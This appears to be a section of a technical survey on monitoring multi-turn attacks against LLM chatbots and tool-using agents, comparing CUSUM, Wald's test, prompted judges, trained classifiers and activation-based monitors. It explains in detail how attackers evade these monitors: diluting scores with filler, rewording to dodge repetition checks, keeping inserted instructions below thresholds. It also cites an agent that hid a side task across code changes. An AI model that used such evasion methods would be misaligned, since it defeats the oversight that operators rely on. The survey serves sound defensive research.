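A plain sum has the opposite problem. If innocent turns score 0.05 on average, the sum reaches 0.7 after 14 turns, and the monitor flags every long chat. The same effect can make a monitor look better in a test than it is. In *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026) point out that in CoSafe, a collection of 1,800 conversations, every gradual attack has three user turns and every comparison conversation has one, so counting turns separates the two groups perfectly. In their own benchmark, attacks and innocent conversations all have eight user turns.

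### Peak plus accumulation

Corll's alternative is meant for proxies, the programs that many companies place between an application and a language model to inspect each request. The formula does not call a second language model because a proxy has to decide quickly and the call would add 100 to 500 milliseconds. An attacker could also manipulate the second model.

The turn scores come from lists of phrases, grouped into categories with fixed weights. Telling the model to switch to another role or mode has a weight of 0.5, and asking it to remember an instruction for later has a weight of 0.4. Claiming that someone in authority has approved the request has a weight of 0.3, as does asking the model to try to get around a rule. A turn's score is the sum of the weights of the categories it matches, up to a maximum of 1. The conversation's score is then

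score = highest turn score + 0.45 × share of turns with a match + 0.15 × (number of categories matched − 1) + bonuses

The proxy blocks the request if the score reaches 0.7. In one of Corll's examples, four turns score 0, 0.3, 0 and 0.5, and the two matches are in different categories. The highest turn score is 0.5, half of the turns have a match, and there is one extra category:

0.5 + 0.45 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 1 = 0.875

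The proxy blocks this conversation. A weighted average in which the last turn counts twice as much as the first would give it only 0.23. Four turns that all score 0.5 in a single category, the case that averaging misses, reach 0.5 + 0.45 = 0.95.

One bonus adds 0.2 when each score is higher than the last over at least three turns. The other adds 0.7 when a user sends at least four near-identical messages in a row, which is enough by itself to block the conversation. This second bonus could catch repeated pressure after refusals, but an attacker can avoid it by rewording each attempt. It would also be triggered by an honest customer who pastes the same long complaint four times.

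Despite its name, the formula accumulates very little. It uses the share of matching turns, not their number, so four matches in four turns and forty in forty both give 0.95. Harmless filler therefore lowers the score. If an attacker's suspicious turns each score 0.5 in one category, mixing four of them with six ordinary turns gives only 0.5 + 0.18 = 0.68. Li and colleagues' tests with inserted chores suggest that such filler barely hinders an attack.

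### How the formula performed

Corll tested the formula on 10,654 conversations.

| Type of conversation | Number | Correctly classified |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written attacks | 9 | 9 |
| Attacks assembled from existing phrases | 579 | 525 |
| Hand-written innocent conversations | 6 | 6 |
| Conversations with one suspicious turn, labeled innocent | 60 | 60 |
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 10,000 | 9,879 |

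Overall, the formula detected 534 of 588 attacks, or 90.8 percent, and flagged 121 of 10,066 innocent conversations, or 1.20 percent. All the false alarms were in the real conversations. Some came from role play, where a user had told the model to stay in character, and others from ordinary discussions of what AI can do. Most of the missed attacks used only phrases with a weight of 0.3 and did not use them in every turn.

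Corll found no public collection of multi-turn prompt injections, so the test used synthetic conversations built from 5,529 sentences in WildJailbreak, a collection of single adversarial prompts. The sentences belonged to four of the monitor's own categories. The 90.8 percent therefore measures how well the formula combines matches when an attack contains the kind of phrase the monitor searches for, not how often real attackers use such phrases.

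The result also depends on the weights. When Corll raised the factor for matching turns from 0.375 to 0.4, detection rose from 77.4 to 89.8 percent, because conversations in which every turn scored 0.3 now just reached 0.7. Corll reports choosing the settings on separate data, but the chart of that search lists the same 588 attacks and 10,066 innocent conversations as the final test, so it isn't clear that the two sets were separate.

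Corll also tested the formula on two collections of attacks in innocuous language, including gradual escalation, and it detected none of them. The 90.8 percent figure excludes these attacks because Corll considers phrase matching unable to detect them. The refund example would probably also score zero, since a scratched item and a closed mailbox match none of the categories.

Signals that don't depend on particular phrases may not be enough either. Mishra and colleagues measured how far a conversation had moved from its opening topic, how much sensitive information it had accumulated and how quickly the model's refusals were declining. Combining the three signals with fixed weights gave an AUC of only about 0.60. Their benchmark pairs each attack with an innocent conversation on the same topic, so a detector can't tell the two apart by topic alone.

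### CUSUM

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, comes from factory quality control, where a machine can drift slightly out of adjustment without producing any single part that is clearly faulty. It adds up how far each score exceeds a normal level:

g(t) = max(0, g(t−1) + s(t) − k)

Here s(t) is the score of turn t, k is the normal level, and g starts at zero. The alarm sounds when g reaches a level the operator chooses. The following table shows invented classifier scores for the eight turns of the refund example. The normal level is 0.43, the CUSUM alarm level is 0.20, and a single-turn filter would flag any turn that scores 0.50 or higher.

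| Turn | What the agent does | Score | Score − 0.43 | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Explains the policy | 0.41 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| 2 | Asks for details | 0.44 | +0.01 | 0.01 |
| 3 | Refunds 50 dollars | 0.48 | +0.05 | 0.06 |
| 4 | Refunds 50 dollars | 0.48 | +0.05 | 0.11 |
| 5 | Refunds 50 dollars | 0.47 | +0.04 | 0.15 |
| 6 | Apologises | 0.49 | +0.06 | 0.21 (alarm) |
| 7 | Refunds 50 dollars | 0.48 | +0.05 | 0.26 |
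| 8 | Changes the email address | 0.49 | +0.06 | 0.32 |

The alarm sounds at turn 6, although no single turn scores 0.50 or higher. By then the customer has received 150 dollars, but the fourth refund and the email change have not happened yet.

The sum has a floor of zero so that an attacker can't use innocent talk to offset later suspicious turns. Without the floor, 20 turns scoring 0.41 each would bring the sum to −0.40. An attack that adds 0.05 per turn would then need 12 turns instead of four to reach the alarm level.

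The choice of k matters a lot. If k were 0.45, the running sum in the refund example would end at 0.19, and the alarm would never sound. With k at 0.43, an honest customer whose turns all score 0.45, perhaps because the complaint is complicated, sets off the alarm at turn 10. Busy accounts cause the same problem for a refund alarm, because one normal level doesn't fit everyone. Filler can also defeat CUSUM, since three harmless turns at 0.41 cancel one suspicious turn at 0.48.

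Yan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDream*, measured what CUSUM contributed to a larger system for detecting multi-turn attacks on a chatbot. They trained a scorer on a language model's internal activations and converted each score r to its log-odds, ln(r / (1 − r)). A score of 0.5 becomes 0, 0.9 becomes 2.2 and 0.99 becomes 4.6, so one very suspicious turn can raise the total as much as many mildly suspicious ones. They set k to the average log-odds in innocent conversations.

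On Yan and colleagues' main benchmark, the full system detected 88.7 percent of attacks with a false-positive rate of 7.9 percent. Without CUSUM, it detected 93.8 percent with a false-positive rate of 13.8 percent. Adding CUSUM therefore reduced false alarms but also made the system miss more attacks. Yan and colleagues did not compare the two versions at the same false-positive rate, so a stricter threshold without CUSUM might have had the same effect. GPT-4o wrote the innocent conversations, and they replaced any that a safety classifier flagged, so the conversations probably contained less suspicious-looking text than real traffic.

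### Wald's test

The alarm level of 0.20 in the refund example is arbitrary. Wald (1945) showed in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* how to calculate such a level from the error rates an operator will accept.

His test uses the *likelihood ratio* of each observation, which is how probable the observation is in an attack divided by how probable it is in an innocent conversation. If a signal appears in 30 percent of attack turns and 10 percent of innocent turns, its ratio is 3. For independent signals, the ratios multiply. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the monitor can keep a running sum. It raises the alarm when the sum reaches about

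ln((1 − miss rate) / false-alarm rate)

and clears the conversation when the sum falls to about

ln(miss rate / (1 − false-alarm rate))

For a miss rate of 10 percent and a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent, the alarm level is ln(0.9 / 0.001) = 6.8 and the clearing level is −2.3. A signal that is three times more likely in an attack than in a normal conversation adds ln 3, or about 1.1, to the score. Six such signals add up to only 6.6, so seven are needed to raise the alarm.

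But turns without the signal count as evidence of innocence. In this example, the signal is absent from 70 percent of attack turns and 90 percent of innocent turns, so each absence adds ln(0.7 / 0.9) = −0.25. An average attack turn then adds only about 0.15. By Wald's approximation, the test would need about 38 turns on average to decide on an attack. It would still need about 15 turns if the operator accepted false alarms in 5 percent of innocent conversations. Neither the refund example nor the sequences in Li and colleagues' main test are that long. To catch such short attacks at a low false-alarm rate, a monitor needs much stronger signals than this one.

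Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average than the sequential probability ratio test, if the observations are independent and follow one fixed distribution (as recounted in *Change, dependence, and discovery*, Tartakovsky, Bartroff and colleagues, 2025).

Replacing s(t) − k with log-likelihood ratios turns CUSUM into a version of Wald's test that has no clearing level and restarts whenever the sum would drop below zero. Each restart is a new chance of a false alarm, so the 0.1 percent calculated above doesn't apply to a CUSUM with the same alarm level. CUSUM is usually judged by how long it runs on average before a false alarm. *Asymptotically Optimal Pointwise and Minimax Quickest Change-point Detection for Dependent Data* (2015) credits Moustakides with proving in 1986 that CUSUM is optimal for any given value of that average.

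### When turns depend on each other

Adding the logarithms is correct only if the turns are independent given whether the conversation is an attack, which is rarely true of real conversations. A customer whose gift arrived broken may mention it in every message, and a monitor that reacts to the mention would count the same fact many times.

Suppose a phrase appears in 3 percent of attacks and 1 percent of innocent conversations, and anyone who uses it once repeats it in every later turn. The first appearance has a ratio of 3. The repeats add no evidence, because they are certain in both cases. After seven turns with the phrase, a monitor that treats turns as independent multiplies seven ratios of 3, gets 2,187, and raises an alarm. The phrase causes false alarms in 1 percent of innocent conversations, ten times the planned rate of 0.1 percent, and catches only 3 percent of attacks.

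The correct calculation uses the probability of each new turn given all the earlier ones. Tartakovsky and colleagues write Wald's test in this general form. In the example, each repeat would have a ratio of 1 and add nothing to the score. But an operator would need a model of how innocent and manipulated conversations continue from any point, which is hard to build from a few recorded attacks.

Even with the correct ratios, the 1948 proof that Wald's test is optimal does not apply when turns depend on one another. The statistician Tze Leung Lai showed in 1981 that the test is still nearly optimal for dependent data when the error rates are very small, provided the average evidence per observation settles quickly enough at a fixed value. In an eight-turn conversation, the average has little time to settle.

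A guarantee against false alarms can still hold under a different condition. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) considers a system that records after each task whether an unsafe event occurred. Without an attack, the probability of such an event must stay below a fixed bound at every step, whatever has happened before. The likelihood ratio at each step then has an expected value of at most 1. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the running product of these ratios ever reaches 1,000 is then at most 1 in 1,000, even if the events depend on one another. The repeated phrase violates the condition because, once it has appeared, it is almost certain to appear again. A monitor could avoid that particular problem by counting each phrase only once per conversation.

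A more practical solution is to set the alarm level from complete recorded conversations. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, count an innocent conversation as a false alarm if it triggers the monitor at any turn, and choose the most sensitive threshold for which

(false alarms + 1) / (innocent conversations + 1) ≤ target rate

With 1,000 recorded conversations and a target false-alarm rate of 1 percent, the monitor may raise a false alarm on at most nine of them. A target of 0.1 percent requires at least 999 conversations with no false alarm. The turns within a conversation can depend on each other in any way, because the method treats each conversation as one case. An operator could also set the alarm level for CUSUM this way, using the highest running sum in each conversation. The guarantee holds on average, and only if future innocent conversations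 resemble the recorded ones.

Schirmer and colleagues compared this simple threshold with more elaborate sequential tests. In one dataset, people deliberately tried to provoke harmful answers from a language model, and Llama Guard, a safety classifier, scored each conversation up to the current turn. One of the sequential tests caught the largest share of harmful conversations, while the threshold raised alarms earlier, but every method caught fewer than 80 percent. Detection was close to 100 percent on another dataset, where the scorer had been trained for the task, so the quality of the scores mattered more than how they were combined.

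### A test with attacks kept below the threshold

The refund example assumes that each turn looks slightly more suspicious than normal, but not enough to flag. Corll (2026), in *Amplify, Don't Create*, built attacks to fit that assumption and tested whether CUSUM could detect them.

Corll took recorded agent runs from a benchmark called AgentDyn and inserted about four instructions into each, such as an order to upload a code repository to an attacker's server. A language model rewrote each instruction until one detector, a judge based on Qwen3-30B, rated it harmless. Another model checked that each insertion still contained a real instruction linked to an action the agent had carried out. The test scores came from a different detector, which the rewriting model had no access to and so couldn't tailor the attacks to. This detector took the higher of two scores, one from a classifier based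 on short sequences of characters and the other from a comparison to known attacks.

The second detector flagged any step that scored 0.50 or higher, and k was the median score of innocent steps, about 0.43. A trajectory no longer counted as a slow attack if any of its insertions scored 0.50 or higher. As a control, Corll put the same number of harmless insertions into other runs.

The selected runs differed even before the insertions. In the repository runs, CUSUM had an AUC of 0.750 on the original text alone, so a high AUC after the insertions would have been weak evidence that CUSUM detected them. Corll therefore measured how much the insertions raised each run's highest running sum and highest single score.

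| | Repository uploads | Other file actions and shopping |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious insertions tried | 24 | 23 |
| Attack trajectories left | 4 | 3 |
| Median rise in running sum, attacks | 0.042 | 0 |
| Median rise in running sum, harmless insertions | 0.015 | 0.024 |
| AUC of the rise | 0.708 | 0.167 |

For repository uploads, the four attacks raised the running sum by 0.051, 0.033, 0.143 and 0.008. When each attack was paired with each of the six control runs, the attack had the larger rise in 17 of the 24 pairs, which gives an AUC of 0.708. The rise in the highest single score had an AUC of only 0.417, which suggests that the difference came from several mildly suspicious steps rather than one conspicuous step.

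This is weak evidence, however. The rise was larger in two of the six control runs than in three of the four attacks. The four attacks came from only three tasks, and Corll found no suitable new tasks in the available benchmarks. Running the same tasks with more models would have added runs but little independent evidence, because the runs share the same structure.

The method failed on the other actions. The inserted instructions scored about 0.41, slightly below k, and none of the three attacks raised the running sum. The detector gave nearly every action about 0.42, whether malicious or harmless, and it scored some ordinary actions higher than the attacks.

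Corll concludes that accumulation can enlarge a margin the turn scorer already has but can't create one. CUSUM can only help with steps that score between roughly 0.45 and 0.50, because a step at or below k adds nothing, however often the attacker repeats it, and the single-step filter already flags a step at 0.50. In an earlier run, Corll aimed for scores between 0.41 and 0.46, with k at 0.451, and the running sum had an AUC of 0.463, no better than guessing.

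CUSUM works well on the invented refund scores because most of them are in the useful range. If every score were 0.04 lower, the running sum would end at 0.07 and would not trigger an alarm.

When an attack is concentrated in a few steps, CUSUM may detect it only slightly better than the highest single score does. Corll also tested both methods on nine such attacks and 40 innocent trajectories. The highest score had an AUC of 0.828, and CUSUM had 0.858. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.033 to 0.100, which includes zero, so CUSUM may have no real advantage.

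The test would have failed with a different k too. Corll tried values from 0.25 to 0.50, and the malicious insertions did not add more to the running sum than the harmless ones at any of them. At 0.25, k was so far below the normal score that almost every step added to the sum. The total seemed to separate attacks from innocent runs, with an AUC of 0.889, but the monitor was mostly detecting long programming tasks.

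## How well do models that read the whole conversation detect gradual attacks?

In Corll's test, CUSUM failed on file actions and shopping because the individual steps produced no signal for it to add up. In the refund example, the suspicious pattern is that each further claim comes only after the agent has paid the one before. A monitor that reads the turns together can use that pattern even if every turn looks ordinary. How well it does so depends on what the operator shows it and what kind of model it is.

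### What the monitor sees

| The monitor reads | Advantage | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The full history | Nothing is left out | A few important lines in a very long text |
| A running summary | The input stays short | Details that seemed harmless at the time |
| Extracted quotations | The exact wording survives | Passages the extractor passed over |
| The current action with some context | The focus is on the step that could do harm | Anything outside that context |

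Giving the monitor the full history is the simplest choice, but the number of tokens it processes grows quickly. If each turn adds 100 tokens and the monitor rereads everything after every turn, it processes 3,600 tokens over eight turns and 82,000 over forty. If it read each turn only once, it would process 800 tokens over eight turns and 4,000 over forty. An operator can avoid some of the repeated work by storing the computation for text that hasn't changed.

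A summary avoids the growth but has to preserve the right facts. In the refund example, "The customer received compensation for a damaged order" accurately summarizes turns 1 to 5 but omits that there were three separate payments. *TRACE* (2026) describes a way to reduce the risk of losing such facts. One component compresses the safety evidence in a trajectory into a few vectors, and a second reads those vectors alongside the original text.

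A monitor can also keep *state*, carrying a record of suspicion from one check to the next. MAGE, a defence for agents, keeps a separate memory of safety-relevant events and judges each pending action against it. Keeping state may matter more than the length of the input. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) cites a study in which an agent spread a hidden side task over several code changes. Showing monitors more history did not help, and only a monitor that tracked the build-up of suspicion caught the task. The attacker in that study was the agent itself, so the result may not apply to a manipulative customer.

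The operator also chooses how often the monitor runs. A check after each completed turn would cover the fourth refund only after the shop had paid it. A check before each tool call could prevent the payment, but it delays every call, including harmless ones such as looking up an order.

A monitor can judge what people say or what the agent does. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) describes several that judge actions, by reading the agent's sequence of tool calls with their arguments and results. One of them, ChainWatch, uses a statistical model to match the sequence to six stages of an attack. Such monitors ignore a customer's persuasive wording, but they also miss the excuses that make a series of refunds suspicious.

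Monitoring an agent's actions helps little if the monitor checks them one at a time. Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec, which checks each tool call against handwritten rules, on MT-AgentRisk, the benchmark of split-up harmful tasks. AgentSpec never intervened, because each call satisfied its rule.

### Prompted monitors

The most direct way to build a conversation monitor is to give a general language model the conversation and ask whether it is heading towards harm. Yueh-Han Chen and colleagues introduced such *sequential monitors* in 2025, together with DecomposedHarm, a collection of harmful tasks split into harmless-looking parts. Each time a new request arrives, the monitor judges the requests so far. It needs no further training, and an operator can change what it looks for by editing the prompt.

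*The Salami Slicing Threat* (2026) proposes a monitoring method called *Cumulative Query Auditing*. After each new message, the system joins all of the user's prompts into one text and asks a model whether the combined text is harmful. If the answer is yes, the chatbot refuses to respond. Otherwise, it answers the latest prompt. The judge can be the chatbot's own model or a smaller one.

The audit covers only the user's prompts, so it omits everything the agent said or did. In the refund example, the audited text would include the customer's complaints but not the four refunds the agent paid. Including the tool calls would add those refunds to the text but make the input longer.

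Joining the prompts also doesn't help if the judge can't infer intent from them. Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, gave the safety classifier Llama Guard 3 all user turns as a single text. On 537 human-written attacks and 2,000 real ChatGPT conversations from the WildChat collection, its AUC was 0.44, so it tended to score the ordinary conversations slightly higher than the attacks. On 149 successful attacks by Crescendo, an automated attacker that escalates step by step, its AUC was 0.19. These dialogues didn't involve tools. Llama Guard is trained to recognize harmful content, not to work out where a conversation is going, so a judge with a suitable prompt could do much better.

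In *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations*, Hu, Salih and colleagues (2026) tested prompted judges on 5,856 attacks and 8,182 innocent conversations. They generated about 55 percent of the attacks and took the rest from published collections. All of the conversations are dialogues, and the attackers want harmful text rather than a harmful action.

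| Prompted judge | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, last four turns | 36.2% | 3.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, two of three checks positive | 37.0% | 3.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, any of three checks positive | 47.1% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 59.1% | 3.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66.1% | 4.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.3% | 5.8% |

The three checks covered the user's real goal, the worst possible misuse and known manipulation tactics. In those two rows, Llama read the full conversation, but the majority vote caught only slightly more attacks than the version given just the last four turns. The prompts also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the extra history. The choice of model mattered much more. Even the best judge missed more than a fifth of the attacks, and it flagged more innocent conversations than the two weaker Claude models did.

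### Classifiers trained on whole conversations

An operator with many labeled conversations can train a smaller model for the task. Hu and colleagues at the security company Zscaler trained one on 98,626 conversations, about half of them attacks. The attacks include gradual escalation, decomposition and repeated pressure after refusals.

The classifier is a *hierarchical transformer*, which processes a conversation in two stages. The first stage takes each message separately and produces one vector summarizing it and one for each of its tokens. The second stage compares the summaries, which can reveal that a user has returned to a refused topic. It can also use the vectors for individual tokens in any message. A final layer converts the result into a probability that the conversation is an attack.

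Reading in two stages saves computation because a transformer compares every token with every other token in its input. A conversation of 24 messages with 256 tokens each has 6,144 tokens, so reading it all at once takes about 37.7 million comparisons in each layer. Reading the messages separately takes 24 × 256², or about 1.6 million. The second stage adds relatively few, since it works mainly with 24 summaries.

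On the same test set as the prompted judges, the classifier detected 92.1 percent of attacks with a false-positive rate of 2.8 percent. It missed about 460 attacks and flagged about 230 innocent conversations. When Hu and colleagues replaced the second stage with a simple average of the message summaries, detection fell to 75.6 percent and the false-positive rate rose to 4.6 percent. A version that could compare summaries but not look back at the original messages detected 90.8 percent of attacks and had a false-positive rate of 5.1 percent. Access to the exact wording therefore mainly reduced false positives on innocent conversations that were structured like attacks.

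The trained classifier had an advantage over the prompted judges because it was trained on conversations much like those in the test. Most of the harmless test conversations come from four collections that also supplied training data. The generated attacks use strategies that also appear in the training set, such as hiding one harmful message late in a harmless chat. Hu and colleagues removed conversations that overlapped with the training data, but this can't remove similarities in style. The gap between the classifier and Claude Opus 4.7 could be smaller on attacks that are new to both.

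The classifier also reads only the latest 24 messages and at most 256 tokens of each, so the beginning of an attack can drop out of its input in a long conversation. It has no special handling for tool calls, so a shop would have to add the agent's actions to the text and retrain the classifier on recorded support conversations.

### Monitors of internal activations

A language model computes long lists of numbers, called *activations*, as it processes text. A monitor with access to them can look for signs of an attack without having a second model read the conversation. DART, which Wang and colleagues built and whose results on planted instructions were discussed earlier, works this way.

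DART takes one list of activations, the *hidden state*, each time a new piece of context arrives, such as a user message or a tool result. It measures how the state has changed since the previous piece. To learn which changes are dangerous, Wang and colleagues subtracted the average change in innocent runs from the average change in attacks. The result is a direction, u. The score of each piece is how far it moves the hidden state along u, and the monitor adds up the scores:

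running sum = (current state − starting state) · u

The intermediate states cancel, so the sum depends only on where the agent started and where it is now. DART raises an alarm when the sum exceeds a threshold based on innocent runs. Several small movements can trigger it as easily as one large one.

Ordinary work also moves the hidden state. On Qwen3-8B, in the runs with planted instructions, each innocent piece lowered the sum by 12.7 on average. Seven such pieces would lower it by about 89, which could easily hide an attack that occupies one or two pieces. Wang and colleagues found that much of this drift reflected how far the run had progressed, whether the text came from a user or a tool, and which tool it was.

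They corrected for it by removing from u the average innocent change and the main ways innocent changes vary. The average innocent piece then added only 0.9. On ASEval, the benchmark with planted instructions, the uncorrected monitor caught 7 to 40 percent of attacks, depending on the agent's model. The corrected monitor caught 60 to 85 percent and raised no false alarms on any of the six models.

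On MT-AgentRisk, where every turn advances the attack, the corrected monitor caught every attack on all six models. Its threshold was meant to give a false-positive rate of 10 percent, but the actual rate averaged 12 percent and ranged from zero on Qwen3-8B to 28 percent on Mistral-24B. Each model's rate comes from only 40 innocent runs, as does the absence of false alarms on ASEval. A monitor that wrongly flags 7 percent of innocent runs in the long run would still have about a 5 percent chance of flagging none in a sample of 40.

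Both benchmarks use agents with tools and attacks fixed in advance, so no attacker reacted to the monitor. The direction u also came from other attacks in the same benchmark. In a test on dialogues without tools, an uncorrected version of the monitor caught between 92 and 100 percent of successful attacks on five models but only 14 percent on Qwen3-30B-A3B. Operators would therefore have to test the monitor on their own models.

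The monitor also mostly detects inserted commands, whether or not they are harmful. In a separate test of planted text, Wang and colleagues put harmful and harmless instructions in the same wrapper. The monitor's direction flagged all of the harmful instructions and 98 percent of the harmless ones, but none of the long passages without instructions. An office assistant that reads emails full of ordinary requests could therefore trigger it often.

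The signal is also weak when an agent misbehaves without any planted or divided instruction. On a benchmark of such cases, a version retrained for them had an AUC of at most 0.65 to 0.71 on the more capable models. Much of the risk in the airline tests by Nakash and colleagues came from this kind of misbehavior, in which agents applied their own rules badly.

DART takes little extra computation because it uses activations the agent has already computed. It added 0.14 to 0.56 seconds per monitored step. A rough reconstruction of a rival method, which uses another model to simulate what the agent might do next, added about 6.7 seconds on the same machine. But DART needs access to the model's internals, which a company that rents a closed model usually doesn't have.

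Detection did not always prevent the attack. After an alarm, DART inserts a reminder that quotes the most suspicious piece of context and tells the agent not to carry it out. On MT-AgentRisk, the reminder lowered the share of attacks that the agent failed to refuse from 84 to 25 percent. The monitor had flagged every attack, so in the remaining 25 percent the agent received the reminder and still did not refuse. In one test of planted instructions that steal data, the reminder raised attack success on Qwen3-8B from 33 to 87 percent, apparently because the small model treated the quoted instruction as a new order.

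### Why gradient-based detection failed

Sheta and colleagues tested another internal signal, with poor results. They started with GradSafe, a detector for single prompts. It adds "Sure" after a prompt, as if the model had begun to comply, and calculates the *gradient*, which describes how the model's parameters would have to change to make that reply more likely. Harmful prompts tend to produce gradients with similar directions. The score is the cosine similarity between the new gradient and the average for known harmful prompts, so it depends on the gradient's direction, not its size.

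To apply this to conversations, Sheta and colleagues scored groups of consecutive user turns and kept the highest score. Their first test compared the 537 attacks written by people with 183 innocent conversations written by a language model. With groups of three turns, the AUC was 0.98. It fell to 0.76 when the 2,000 real conversations from WildChat replaced the generated ones. At the threshold chosen on the generated conversations, the false-positive rate rose from 8.7 to 90.9 percent.

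The generated conversations were polished chats about subjects such as cooking and travel, and most had only two turns. Real users role-play, argue and ask about sensitive subjects, which can produce gradients like those of an attack. Part of the difference may come from length, because a longer conversation gives the detector more groups to score and so more chances to produce a high score. But the extra chances can't explain all of the difference, because the false-positive rate still rose from 15.3 to 90.7 percent when the detector scored the whole history once.

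More context made the detector worse on the main model, Llama 3.1 8B.

| Text scored at once | AUC, attacks by people | Detection rate at 10% false positives, attacks by people | AUC, successful Crescendo attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One user turn | 0.810 | 50.8% | 0.502 |
| Two user turns | 0.787 | 42.3% | 0.365 |
| Three user turns | 0.761 | 40.0% | 0.305 |
| All user turns | 0.738 | 32.0% | 0.316 |

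Sheta and colleagues attribute the decline to *dilution*, in which the harmful part is still present but makes up a smaller share of the total. In a simplified example, one turn contributes a gradient of length 1 in the harmful direction, and the surrounding turns contribute a gradient of length 2 at a right angle to it. The harmful turn alone has a cosine similarity of 1 with the harmful direction, but all the turns together have a similarity of 1 / √(1² + 2²), or about 0.45. Dilution does not shrink DART's running sum, because movement at a right angle to u adds nothing to it. Innocent movement along u does distort the sum, and the correction removes that movement.

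Crescendo defeated the detector even when the detector scored one turn at a time, which dilution doesn't explain. Crescendo adapts its messages to the chatbot's replies, though it did not try to fool the detector. Its messages are polite and formal, and the harmful content usually appears only in the chatbot's answers. The detector reads only the user's messages, so it can block a request before the chatbot responds, but it never sees those answers. With two or more turns, the detector ranked successful attacks below ordinary conversations.

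The explanation also fails on a second model. With Qwen2.5-7B, all AUCs for the attacks by people were between 0.55 and 0.59, and scoring the whole history worked best. On Llama, removing the estimated effect of innocent context lowered the three-turn AUC from 0.76 to between 0.67 and 0.72, which suggests that the innocent and harmful parts of the signal overlap.

These results are evidence against joining turns into one text and reading a gradient from it. Conversation history can still help, since the classifier by Hu and colleagues improved when it could compare turns. That classifier learned which turns to emphasize, while the gradient detector applied a rule for single prompts to a longer text.

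### Defences that change the agent's next action

A monitor normally produces a score, and another program decides what to do with it. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (Dai, Ji and colleagues, 2026) combines the two steps for agents with tools. Before each action, its defence, ReDiR, rereads the trajectory, compresses the safety evidence into eight vectors, and feeds them to the agent's model, which then writes the next action. If the earlier turns add up to a harmful task, the vectors should lead the agent to end the task.

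The training relies on a model being more likely to refuse a harmful task when someone states it openly. Dai and colleagues first present each task in one explicit request and collect the model's safe response. They then train the compression step so that the model gives the same response when the task is spread over several turns. Innocent examples in the training set teach it not to interfere with normal work.

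They tested ReDiR on MT-AgentRisk with real tools and compared it with MAGE, the defence with a separate safety memory, and ToolShield. ToolShield, from Li and colleagues, explores each tool in advance and adds safety advice to the agent's instructions. All three defences could learn only from 55 tasks involving a file system. The following table shows how often the agent carried out the harm in 295 tasks with other tools.

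| Agent's model | No defence | ToolShield | MAGE | ReDiR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 59.0% | 51.9% | 25.4% | 6.1% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 41.0% | 26.1% | 15.9% | 0.0% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 63.4% | 49.2% | 33.6% | 6.8% |

An attack can also fail because the agent makes a mistake or runs out of time. Dai and colleagues therefore counted how often the agent deliberately stopped before causing harm. With ReDiR, it did so in 86 to 98 percent of tasks, compared with 31 to 40 percent without a defence. The ReDiR figure is the closest to a detection rate, but it includes attacks the agent would have refused anyway.

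ReDiR and ToolShield caused no unnecessary refusals on 50 harmless tasks. MAGE caused unnecessary refusals on five of the tasks, three involving a database and two on the command line. Fifty tasks are too few to establish a low false-positive rate for any of the three.

The 295 tasks used tools that were not in ReDiR's training tasks, but they split up the harm in the same way, because both sets came from the same benchmark. ReDiR helped much less on AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection. It lowered attack success on Qwen3.5-9B from 20.7 to 13.1 percent, while MAGE lowered it to 1.2 percent. MAGE also reduced the share of innocent tasks completed from 83.5 to 69.1 percent, which ReDiR did not. An operator mainly worried about planted instructions might still prefer MAGE.

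ReDiR increased the average time per action by 16 to 24 percent, or between 0.6 and 4.9 seconds depending on the model. MAGE added 1.5 seconds on Qwen and 3.8 on Ministral. On Gemma, actions took less time on average with MAGE than with no defence, probably because the agent took different actions. MAGE also needs more than 8 gigabytes of extra GPU memory for its second model, while ReDiR needs at most about 3 megabytes because it reuses the agent's own model. Training took about 61 GPU-hours for MAGE and 38 for ReDiR.

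Reusing the agent's model also matters for accuracy. When Dai and colleagues compressed the trajectory with a smaller model from the same family, the false-positive rate in a small test ranged from zero to 45 percent, depending on the number of vectors. ReDiR, like DART, therefore suits operators who run their own models.

### Why the rates can't be ranked

DART detected 100 percent of attacks and the trained classifier detected 92.1 percent, but the classifier had a much lower false-positive rate and the two were tested differently, so these figures don't show that DART is better. DART monitored agents carrying out divided tasks, while the classifier read dialogues with many kinds of attack.

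A detector's measured detection rate can depend heavily on whether a study counts every attack attempt or only the successful ones. *AgentShield* (2026) presents a detector that uses decoys, such as fake tools, to reveal when an attacker has taken control of an agent. It flagged 25.8 to 36.5 percent of all attack attempts, but 90.7 to 100 percent of the successful ones on commercial models. Agents ignored most of the attacks, so there was often no compromise to detect.

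Results are hard to compare even when studies use the same benchmark. Wang and colleagues and Dai and colleagues both tested ToolShield on MT-AgentRisk. In the first study, ToolShield reduced attack success by 29 percentage points on average, from 84 to 55 percent. In the second, the reduction was only 7 to 15 points on the 295 tasks. The agents ran on different models, and Dai and colleagues limited ToolShield to advice learned from file-system tasks. Wang and colleagues also count an attack as successful if the agent's final reply is not a refusal, whereas Dai and colleagues require the agent to have completed the harm.

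Detection rates can depend as much on which attacks are tested as on which monitor is used. The system in *SafeDream*, which included CUSUM, caught most of the attacks on its main benchmark. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) reports that a running sum of harmfulness scores caught only 12.1 percent of successful attacks based on personas and role play, with a false-positive rate of 15.1 percent.

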